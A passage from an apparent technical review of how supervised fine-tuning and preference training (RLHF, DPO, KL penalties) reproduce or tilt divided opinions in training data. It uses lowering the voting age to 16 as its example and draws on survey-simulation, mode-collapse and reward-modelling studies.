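The KL divergence here is the amount by which the model's average loss on the whole population exceeds the lowest possible loss. Whether two answers match depends only on the pair, so the probability of a match can differ between the target and the model by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers, so the two match probabilities differ by at most √KL.

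If the excess loss is 0.01, the gap can be at most 0.1. For a model at q = 0.9 on an even split, the excess loss is 0.511, so the limit is 0.71, while the actual gap is 0.32. A small gap doesn't guarantee a low loss, since a model that swaps a 70/30 split for 30/70 has no gap but a high loss. The bound also becomes useless for long texts, because the excess loss adds up over the words. At 0.01 per word, the excess loss reaches 1 after 100 words, and the limit is then 1, which no gap can exceed anyway. Applying the bound to the stance shares alone is more informative, because errors that affect only the wording are then left out.

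To test the theory, Skobelev and colleagues built two artificial languages in which they knew the exact probability of every next token given the previous 16. They trained 100 small GPT models at each of 100 dataset sizes for each language, 20,000 in all. Each run had its own data and random starting point, so they could measure all three parts of the gap.

For the language with 1,024 tokens, the models started from random weights and trained on between 32,000 and 1 million sequences. The alignment term was negative at every size. With the least data it outweighed the other two terms, making the models too varied, but at most sizes the models were too uniform. For the language with 50,000 tokens, Skobelev and colleagues first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens, then fine-tuned them on between 500 and 1 million sequences. With 500 sequences, the average collision probability was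 about 4.5 times the target's, almost entirely because of variance between runs. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and never made up more than 31% of the gap.

More data moved the models toward the target in both languages. Models that started out far too varied became too uniform at most dataset sizes, so the initial bias didn't determine the direction of the later errors. A sharper version of the bound held in all 150,000 contexts that Skobelev and colleagues checked, and the typical error was 14% of the maximum it allowed. The two set-ups differed in language, model size and starting point, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one. The tokens also had no meaning, and a typical context had well over 100 plausible continuations rather than two opposing sides. The experiment supports the mathematics, but doesn't show that a pretrained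 model will drop its usual stance as easily.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The prediction that SFT will reproduce the split assumes enough data, enough capacity, training that ends near the optimum, sampling at a temperature of 1, and test prompts that resemble the training prompts.

A small dataset can have the wrong split. If a developer draws ten answers at random from an evenly divided population, there is a 34% chance that seven or more will be on one side. Skobelev and colleagues show that for a model that copies the frequencies it sees, the expected collision ratio, R, is 1 + (N − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers and N is the effective number of options, which is 2 for an even split. The ratio is 1.1 with ten answers and 1.001 with 1,000. The formula isn't exact for a neural network, which also learns from other prompts. Training for more epochs, or passes through the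 data, only fits a wrong split more closely, while stopping early leaves the model somewhere between that split and its initial stance. Deliberately collecting five answers on each side avoids the sampling error in the split, but still gives the model few arguments to learn from.

Rare positions may need more data than common ones. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT narrows the range of a model's outputs, which they attribute to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting of earlier knowledge. Some narrowing is expected when the data covers only one question. But neglect of rare patterns could cause a model to lose the minority side of a 95/5 split even if it reproduces a 50/50 split.

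A model needs very little capacity to learn the split on one question, although a model that is too limited could learn one overall split and apply it to every question. Excess capacity causes problems when each wording has only one answer, because the model can memorise it. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple version of this problem, in which a model has more adjustable parameters than training examples and the labels are partly random. With well-timed early stopping, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grows. If training continues indefinitely, they go to 0 or 1, and the loss on new examples grows without limit. A language model is far more complicated, but many epochs on individually labelled wordings could plausibly have the same effect.

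Memorisation is less harmful when all the answers share one prompt, because the model can't give both sides a probability near 1, however many epochs it trains for. Even if it memorises all 1,000 answers word for word, 500 from each side, its loss is lowest when it gives each answer a probability of 1/1,000, so each side still has a total probability of 1/2.

If each wording of a question has only one answer in the training data, the model's answers may also stay split across wordings, even if it always answers a given wording the same way. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled 30% of the cats in an image dataset as objects and trained a classifier until it made no errors on the training set. The classifier then labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, although it gave only one answer for each image. A language model that behaved this way would seem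 to have collapsed to one answer if someone repeated the same wording 100 times, but its answers to 100 new wordings would be evenly divided.

Early stopping may end training before the model has left its old stance. The optimal stopping point in Wu and colleagues' analysis depends on the true probabilities, which developers don't know. They can instead monitor the loss on held-out examples, if these have the same split as the population they want to match. The choice of epoch can matter a good deal. In tests on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the calibration of confidence scores could fall considerably from one epoch to the next.

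The order of the data and the size of the updates also affect the model's final probability of answering "Yes". If all the answers in favour come before all the answers against, the model can end up leaning toward the later ones. And if every example changes z by the full slope, a single "Yes" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.62. Shuffling the data and reducing the size of the updates toward the end of training limit both effects.

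The dataset and the number of epochs affect how much the sampling temperature matters. A model that stops at 0.6 is much more sensitive to a low temperature than one that many epochs have pushed to 0.99. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of greedy decoding missing a majority answer because its probability was split among several first tokens. A model gave the first tokens of various names for Saint Basil's Cathedral a total probability of 0.501, but chose a wrong answer whose single first token had a probability of 0.312.

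The loss covers only the prompts in the training data. A small dataset contains few wordings of each question, and training on it for many epochs can tie the answers to those wordings. Early stopping reduces that risk but may leave the model's original stance in place for unfamiliar prompts. A model that splits evenly on "Should the voting age be lowered to 16?" could therefore still give its old neutral answer to "What do you think about votes at 16?"

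## Do fine-tuned models reproduce the split in practice?

Models fine-tuned on survey answers nearly reproduce the split among respondents, provided the training data includes a few thousand answers. There is less evidence on free-text arguments, and it is less encouraging. In the most relevant experiment, a small model fine-tuned on equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles then wrote mostly right-leaning ones.

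### Training on individual survey answers

The most thorough test is the survey experiment in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Skobelev and colleagues used two US opinion surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies, along with data from 22 countries in the World Values Survey. Each training example was one person's answer to one question. The prompt described the person's demographic group, for example by decade, age, race, sex, region and education, and then asked for the letter of one answer option. People in the same group often disagree, for instance about the death penalty, so identical prompts could have conflicting answers in the training data.

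They fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, here less than 1% of the model's size. The training sets ranged from 8 examples to 4.7 million. They then rescaled each model's probabilities for the option letters to add up to 1 and calculated the collision ratio, R, for every question and group with at least 60 respondents. The table shows the median R on the GSS.

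| Model | Before training | Highest after training, at any dataset size | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |

An R above 1 means the answers are too uniform. A model that always gave the same answer to an evenly divided two-option question would have an R of 2. Across all three surveys, three of the models started with a median R between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

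The 3,000 examples are sparse for the GSS experiment, which covered 376 questions and about 2,500 groups. They average about eight answers per question, so a model trained on them had seen no answers from most groups on most questions. Either the models applied what they had learned about one question or group to others, or they mainly learned how divided people tend to be.

Qwen3.5 2B began with an R close to 1. Small training sets made it worse, raising R to as much as 2.22 on the GSS, and larger ones brought it back down. A developer with only a small set of answers on votes at 16 could therefore make a model more one-sided by training on them, even if the answers covered both sides.

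R does not depend on which side is ahead, so Skobelev and colleagues also report the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to other options for the two distributions to match. Before training, the median distance ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 across the twelve combinations of model and survey. Even Qwen3.5 2B, whose R was nearly perfect, had a median distance of at least 0.32. Its answers were about as varied as people's, but its common answers were often not the ones people commonly gave.

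For models trained on all the data, the median distance was between 0.06 and 0.11. On a two-option question, an error of 0.06 would turn an even split into 56/44, and an error of 0.11 into 61/39. The distance fell almost steadily as the training sets grew, whereas R was already close to 1 at 3,000 examples. This suggests the models learned how divided people were sooner than they learned which way people leaned.

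These comparisons include the respondents whose answers were in the training data, so Skobelev and colleagues repeated the comparisons with respondents they had not used to train the models or monitor training. With all the data, the median R was between 1.03 and 1.08, and the median total variation distance was between 0.19 and 0.28. Much of the larger distance is probably noise, since some of these comparisons rest on only five people. The split among five people drawn at random from an evenly divided group differs from 50/50 by 0.19 on average.

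The experiment is good evidence that SFT can reproduce a split, but it doesn't show the models' default stance because every prompt described a demographic group. The answers were also single letters. To test longer answers, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on programs people had submitted to programming contests, then sampled 32 programs per problem at a temperature of 1. They compared the programs' structure because two programs are rarely identical. On the problems where they could compare a model before and after training, the median R moved from 1.64 to 0.97 for the model whose programs had been most alike, and from 0.74 to 0.92 for the model whose programs had been most varied.

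SFT can thus increase or decrease the variety of long answers. But structure is a poor guide to stance. An essay for votes at 16 and an essay against can have the same structure, and this kind of measure would score them as near-duplicates.

### Copying the sample and its errors

If SFT reproduces the training split, it should also reproduce the sampling error in a small training set. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* tests this by using the training answers themselves as a baseline, which most similar work leaves out. The researchers drew 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from each of five large surveys, fine-tuned models on 20 questions per survey, and treated the full survey as the ground truth. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey, which here is not rescaled to a maximum of 1.

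| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution shift alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |
| The training answers themselves | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

Plain fine-tuning removed most of the initial error and left the models about as far from the full survey as their training sample was. Within individual groups, the models were closer to the full survey than the sample was in 48% to 63% of cases, depending on the survey, which is not much better than chance. This is roughly what we would expect from a model that copies its training data faithfully.

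Distribution shift alignment (DSA) adds a second stage of training to correct the sampling errors. It assumes that changing one characteristic, such as living in a city instead of the countryside, shifts people's answers in much the same way regardless of their other characteristics. The method estimates each shift from all pairs of groups that differ only in that characteristic. It then trains the model to show the same shift, adjusting its answers for the smaller group in each pair because smaller samples are less reliable. After this stage, the model was closer to the truth than the sample was for 94% to 99% of groups. The method worked even though its assumption often fails in real surveys, where characteristics such as age and education are related.

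The same experiments also tested whether fine-tuning ties a split to the exact wording of the prompt. The researchers had another model reword each prompt in four ways and measured how much the answer distributions differed between versions. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence (without the square root) was between 0.009 and 0.018 before training and between 0.0004 and 0.0016 after plain fine-tuning, so the split changed very little with rewording. But the reworded prompts still asked for one of the same listed options, and the researchers say that free-text answers remain untested.

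### New questions and new groups

Reproducing a split on questions in the training data is easier than predicting the split on new ones. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) studied prediction on new questions in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the distribution of answers in each of 22 US groups. They trained on whole distributions instead of individual answers, minimising the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. SFT on individual answers in the right proportions has the same target, but sampling the answers one at a time adds noise.

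The models were tested on about 500 Pew questions from surveys outside the training data and on 133 questions from the GSS, which a different organisation runs. For each model, the table compares the Wasserstein distance after fine-tuning with the distance under the best prompting method.

| Model | Other Pew surveys: prompting | Other Pew surveys: fine-tuned | GSS: prompting | GSS: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
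| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Giving every option the same probability produces a distance of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the GSS, so the smallest model was barely better than that before training. Fine-tuning cut the distances by roughly a third to two fifths, but they were still about three times the distance between each survey's results and a resample of its own respondents (0.031 for the Pew questions and 0.033 for the GSS). The 70-billion-parameter model started well ahead of the others but finished only slightly ahead on the Pew questions.

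The gains extended to groups that were missing from the training data. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between prompting and the resampling limit for the 22 groups in the training data, and 43.1% for groups outside it. The training data had no age groups, for example, yet the distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. From the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data as SubPOP contains to reach a distance of 0.07.

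They also tested a method that combines several models, each fine-tuned on text from a different community. It reduced the error rate in predicting the most popular answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, far worse than the score from giving every option the same probability. A model can therefore get better at predicting the most popular answer while misrepresenting how popular that answer is.

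*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* reports a similar pattern across countries. The researchers trained models on answers from 46 countries in the World Values Survey, then tested them on new questions, on eight African countries outside the training data, and on new questions in those eight countries.

| Qwen3 32B | New questions | New countries | Both |
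|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Distribution shift alignment | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.069 |

DSA helped most with new questions in familiar countries. It helped less elsewhere, probably because a shift between city and countryside in one set of countries may not hold in another.

Training on other political questions would probably help a developer who wants a model to reflect opinion on votes at 16, but it is a poor replacement for training on answers to that question. All of these experiments put a group or country in the prompt and take the distribution from the model's probabilities for the answer options. None had the model write an argument.

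### Contradictory solutions in mathematics

A pretrained model already has a stance, which makes it hard to tell whether a wrong split comes from that stance or from fine-tuning. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, so they were as consistent as the correct ones.

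A model that only reproduces the frequencies in this data should give half the probability to the correct solution and the other half to all the wrong solutions together. Krestnikov uses this as the null result, so only a share above 50% is evidence that the model prefers correct solutions. Calculating the share requires adding up the probabilities of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, which for random errors was 12 per problem on average. The table shows this share for both kinds of error, along with the share calculated with only the single wrong solution in the training data.

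| Parameters | Random errors, all counted (%) | Random errors, one counted (%) | Consistent false rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 48.8 |

When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct solutions got slightly less than half of the probability at every model size. This was mostly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. On problems where the lengths matched, the correct solutions got between 46.7% and 49.3%. In a later experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, they got between 49.3% and 50.7%, so these models reproduced the even split almost exactly.

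When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 59.0% probability, 9 points above their share of the training data. Small models spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in the data, so the smaller models' low figures don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related task with no errors in the training data, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1% probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

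The usual test for a preference compares the correct solution with one wrong solution, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose there are ten possible errors and the model cannot predict which one will occur. If it matches the training frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any one error, even though the model has no preference between right and wrong. In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-parameter model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. That is 37 points above chance, about four times the real excess.

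The same mistake is easy to make with stances. If 500 answers supporting votes at 16 all use the same sentence and 500 opposing answers all differ, a model that reproduces the data perfectly will give the supporting sentence a probability of 0.5 and each opposing answer 0.001. Comparing one answer from each side would suggest overwhelming support, although the two sides are equally common.

### When one side is easier to predict

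A model may assign less probability to random errors because it cannot predict which error will come next. Krestnikov tested this by varying how the training data picked each wrong answer. Every model was scored against the same kind of list, with about 17.5 possible wrong answers per problem. The figures below are for a model with 474 million parameters.

| What determined the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer (%) |
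|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9 |
| One digit in the problem | 43.4 |
| Two digits | 49.2 |
| Three digits | 48.8 |
| All the numbers, in a way the models failed to learn | 54.8 |

When one visible digit determined the wrong answer, the model could learn to predict the error, and the correct answer's share fell below half. The correct answer kept its advantage when the pattern was too hard to learn. The one-digit result was similar in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

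However, this doesn't show that the model came to prefer the wrong answer. The correct answer still held 65.1% against the wrong answer that the false pattern predicted. Its share of the whole list fell below half because the model also gave some probability to the other wrong answers. Krestnikov could not determine whether the model had moved toward the false pattern or had just become less certain of the correct answer. One consistent rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each solution, was an exception to the general result. The correct solutions held 55.6% against it in the 86-million-parameter model, and the reason is unclear.

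Krestnikov also tried uneven splits. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models ranked the wrong solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, this rose to 90%. A model that reproduced these splits exactly would rank the wrong solution first every time, so the figures show that the models tended to follow the majority, but not how closely they matched its size. With one, two and four random errors for each correct solution, the correct solution's share was 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, compared with the 50%, 33.3% and 20% that exact reproduction would have given. A consistent minority can therefore be overrepresented when the majority is inconsistent.

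The two positions on voting at 16 probably resemble two consistent rules more than a correct solution and a random error, because people on each side tend to repeat a few familiar arguments. The models came closest to reproducing the split when both sides followed consistent rules. But if a developer collects supporting answers from a single campaign and opposing answers from a wide range of people, the supporting side will be much easier to predict. The results for random errors suggest that the supporting side could then gain several points even with p = 0.5.

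The comparison is limited because a model can work out the correct solution from a mathematics problem, but the voting-age question doesn't determine which side is right. Krestnikov's models also had no earlier training, so there was no existing stance to change. The result for consistent errors seems to extend beyond mathematics. In Wikipedia paragraphs where every "Paris" became "Tokyo" and every "France" became "Japan", models ranked the true version first in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

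### Free text from both sides

Since at least 2020, researchers have been able to train one model to argue either side of a topic in free text. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) describes a model that writes arguments for or against a topic according to a code in the prompt, and *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (2024) uses debates between models to train the same ability. In both, the prompt specifies the side, so neither paper shows which side a model takes without that instruction.

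Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, came closer to a direct test. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles, with 506 each from outlets that the ratings organisation AllSides classed as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. They gave the model the headline and successive passages of each article, had it write the next 64 tokens each time, and joined the results into a new article. A separate model, which had scored 0.92 out of 1 on human-written articles, classified the new articles by political leaning.

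Before fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning and 47.9% were centrist, which leaves about 5% left-leaning. After fine-tuning on the balanced articles, 53.7% were right-leaning and around 35% were centrist, which leaves about 11% left-leaning. The training seems to have roughly doubled the left-leaning share, but that share was still far below the target of a third, and the right-leaning share rose further above it.

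This is evidence against fine-tuned models reproducing the split, but the experiment is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which can make a nearly even split look lopsided. The ratings applied to outlets rather than individual articles, and a right-leaning outlet can publish a neutral report. The articles also covered many different events, so the data was balanced overall but not necessarily on each subject.

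The classifier may also have been less accurate because GPT-2's writing was often poor. One article, about Donald Trump's immigration policy, repeated "it is a position that he has held for years" several times in a row. The classifier gave it a 99.6% probability of being centrist, but Wang and colleagues read its framing as having moved to the right. A larger model, sampled at a temperature of 1 on questions with a known split, might have given a quite different result.

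### Training on the model's own articles

Wang and colleagues then trained the next model on the 1,518 generated articles, and repeated this for ten generations. The right-leaning share rose to 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. The training data was no longer balanced after the first generation, so the later increase is weak evidence about the effect of training on an even split. It does show how a moderate imbalance can grow when a developer trains each model on the previous model's output.

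Adding some human-written articles back into the training data reduced the drift. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original articles, 41.9% of tenth-generation articles were right-leaning. Keeping all the earlier training data gave 42.7%. Training for 25 epochs instead of 5 slowed the drift at first but did not stop it, and it made the writing worse.

The original articles helped because they were balanced. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues started with 1,518 centrist articles and again kept 10% of them in every round. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

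Repeated training on human text doesn't seem to cause the same drift. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured a gap between groups in how accurately models identified people's occupations from short biographies. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 over several rounds of training on human-written text, but reached between 14 and 20, depending on the method, when models trained on text they had generated themselves. The study measured occupational bias rather than stance, but it suggests that developers who expand a small set of human arguments with generated ones should check the split again after every round.

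### Diluting one side with neutral text

The balance of opinion in a model's original training data also seems to matter. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three model families with separate training data, comparing the political content of that data with the models' stances on eight policy issues. The two were strongly correlated for most base models. However, the researchers did not vary the data, and a correlation can be strong even if the models exaggerate every imbalance.

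Neutral examples on unrelated topics can weaken a stance learned from one-sided data, but they give the model no opposing answers to learn. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), fine-tuning a model on 200 left-leaning examples about economics also moved its answers on other subjects to the left, by an average of 0.20 on the paper's alignment scale. Adding 200 neutral examples about programming, productivity and everyday tasks cut the shift to 0.10, but it remained statistically significant in all ten subject areas. With right-leaning examples, the same mixture left a significant shift only on the environment and science.

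## Why does preference training tip divided data toward one side?

SFT pulls a model toward the split in the training data because its loss is lowest when the model takes each side as often as the data does. Preference training instead converts the share of labellers who prefer each side into a difference in score, then trains the model to produce the higher-scoring answer more often. Unless the KL penalty is large, the model will take a side in a large majority of its answers even if only a small majority of labellers preferred it.

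### From a small majority to a large one

Suppose labellers compare one answer in favour of votes at 16 with one against, and a share p of them prefer the answer in favour. The reward model predicts this share as σ(r_for − r_against), and its loss is lowest when the prediction equals p. The best-fitting gap in reward is therefore

r_for − r_against = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing the probability of one answer by that of the other gives the odds:

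π(for)/π(against) = [π_ref(for)/π_ref(against)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and note that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, training raises the labellers' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the best policy argues in favour if the reference model is evenly split.

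| Labellers in favour | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Preference training reproduces the split among labellers only when β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1. When β is low, the penalty for always taking the majority side is smaller than the gain in reward. If 55% of labellers are in favour, the reward gap between the two sides is 0.20, so a model that goes from an even split to always arguing in favour gains 0.10 in average reward. This change also adds 0.69β to the penalty, which is far more than the gain at β = 1 but only 0.014 at β = 0.02.

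DPO has the same optimum. Its loss on a divided pair is lowest when β times the change in the log-odds equals ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the formula above in another form. If every labeller prefers the same side, no finite change fits the labels perfectly, so DPO keeps pushing the model toward that side at any β. Consistent with this, Dierking and colleagues found nearly complete collapse at every β they tried when they ran DPO on unanimous labels.

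### When the labellers split evenly

When preference data is evenly split (p = 0.5), the reward gap is zero and the best policy keeps the reference model's odds. If that model argued in favour 80% of the time, the best policy still does, whereas SFT on the same 500 answers for and 500 against would have moved the model to 50%.

A smaller KL penalty doesn't help. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities whatever the penalty's weight (β), so training never makes the rarer one more likely relative to the other.

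When the rewards differ, β determines whether the labellers or the reference model has more influence. Suppose the reference model argues in favour 80% of the time, but 55% of labellers prefer the answer against. The best policy argues in favour 77% of the time at β = 1, 35% at β = 0.1 and 0.02% at β = 0.02. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the preference flips when β equals the reward gap divided by the difference in log-probabilities under the reference model, which here is 0.20/1.39, or about 0.14. None of the three settings comes close to the labellers' 45%. A β a little above 0.1 would match it, but would be wrong for a question with a different majority or initial stance.

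Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly find, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, that even a perfect reward model doesn't make the policy match people's preferences unless β = 1 and the reference model gives the competing answers equal probability. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the policy almost never gives the answer the minority prefers. This can happen even at β = 1 if the reference model gives one of the answers almost no probability.

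To see how evenly reference models divide probability, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and compared their probabilities. The model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect length is partly responsible, because each extra word lowers a text's probability. With probabilities this uneven, training will distort preferences between particular texts. But comparing single texts can mislead about stance, as it did about correctness in Krestnikov's experiment, so a model's initial stance has to be measured separately.

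Exact ties are also easily broken. If a developer samples 1,000 labellers from an evenly divided population, the sample will split 516 to 484 or more unevenly about a third of the time. If the reference model favours neither side, a 516–484 split leads the trained model to give the larger side's answer 65% of the time at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.02. Deliberately balancing the labels removes this sampling error, but not the randomness of training the reward model. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that when options are tied, this randomness will probably give one a slightly higher reward, and the language model will then favour it for no good reason.

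### When the quality of the writing decides the side

The two-answer formula treats all the answers on a side as equally good. In free text, labellers also care about clarity, tone and evidence, so rewards vary within each side. The odds between the sides then depend on the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all the answers on each side. When β is small, the few answers with the highest rewards make up most of this sum.

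Suppose the reference model has four equally likely answers. The two in favour both have a reward of 0, and the two against have rewards of 0.2 and −0.2, so both sides have the same average reward. At β = 1 the best policy is almost even, with 50.5% of answers against. At β = 0.1 it argues against 79% of the time, and at β = 0.02 it nearly always gives the single best answer against. Equal average rewards therefore don't guarantee an even split. If professional campaigners wrote one side's answers and members of the public wrote the other's, the model could favour the side with the best-written answers even though the labellers were evenly divided on the issue.

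### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of minority views to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts the resulting pressure toward one answer. An example from Xiao and colleagues supports the second view. If 51% of labellers prefer one answer and there is no penalty, the best policy gives that answer every time.

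The two explanations are compatible. The penalty is the only part of the objective that keeps the minority side in the model's answers, so removing it makes the tilt worse. Slocum and colleagues object that a single weight, β, controls both how much variety the penalty preserves and how close it keeps the model's text to what the reference model would write. A developer who raises β to protect the minority side therefore also ties the model more closely to its old stance and loses some of the improvement that preference training was meant to bring.

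GX-Chen and colleagues make the broadest claim, which is that the objective itself is usually to blame and not the algorithm that optimises it. They call a policy diverse if it gives a high probability to every high-reward answer, and they identify two common conditions in which the best policy is not:

- β is small and the rewards differ, even slightly. A gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, makes the better answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other.
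- The rewards are equal, but the reference model finds one answer much more likely than the other. In this case the collapse occurs at any β.

Under either condition, more computing power, better data and a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to a one-sided optimum. Their paper's title overstates the result, though, because their own examples include values of β at which several good answers keep a high probability. They also tested the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the penalty and which many researchers expect to preserve variety. It has a different optimum, but the number of answers that keep a high probability still depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference model. Xiao and colleagues likewise show that switching to another divergence in the same family doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

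These results describe the best possible policy, and a real model may end up somewhere else. Stopping training early leaves it nearer to its initial stance, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias without eliminating it. Training could also err in the other direction. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each answer as valid or invalid. With a small β, the ideal policy gives almost only valid answers, in the reference model's proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, and it can much more easily learn to write one valid answer, word by word. Since a small β makes validity matter far more than closeness to the reference model, the paper predicts qualitatively that training is likely to move toward a handful of safe answers. If so, a model could collapse to one side even when both sides have the same reward.

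Some developers now use no KL penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows training curves for an OLMo 2 7B model with β = 0, in which the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. That run used tasks with checkable answers, where training should favour the best answer, but the same setting would be a poor choice for contested questions.

Favouring the majority isn't always a mistake in preference training either. Slocum and colleagues note that labellers disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this is probably random error. Amplifying the majority helps cancel out such errors, as taking a vote would. But the reward model can't distinguish random error from real disagreement. If 55% of labellers firmly support voting at 16 and 45% firmly oppose it, the labels look the same as if all of them had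 been unsure and leaned slightly in favour. A strong tilt toward the majority might be reasonable if the labellers were unsure, but if their views are firm, it overrides nearly half of them.

### More than two positions

The reward model gives the higher score to the answer most labellers prefer when there are only two, but with three or more the majority's favourite can lose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They treat the labeller's identity as "hidden context", which is information that affects the labels but is not given to the reward model.

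Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours, which also works with proposed voting ages. Suppose three labellers rank the ages 16, 17, 18, and the other two rank them 17, 18, 16. A first place is worth two points and a second place one.

| Voting age | Points | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 70% |
| 16 | 6 | 60% |
| 18 | 2 | 20% |

Three of the five labellers think 16 is the best option, but the usual reward model, fitted to their comparisons, gives 17 the highest reward, about 0.31 above 16. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each option equal probability, the best policy recommends 17 about 95% of the time. If the developer had left out 18, the least popular option, the labellers would have preferred 16 to 17 by three to two, and the best policy would have recommended 16 about 98% of the time. The dominant stance can therefore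 depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the three who favour 16 dishonestly rank 17 last, the totals become 6 for 16, 5 for 18 and 4 for 17, so 16 wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this may give labellers an incentive to misreport their preferences.

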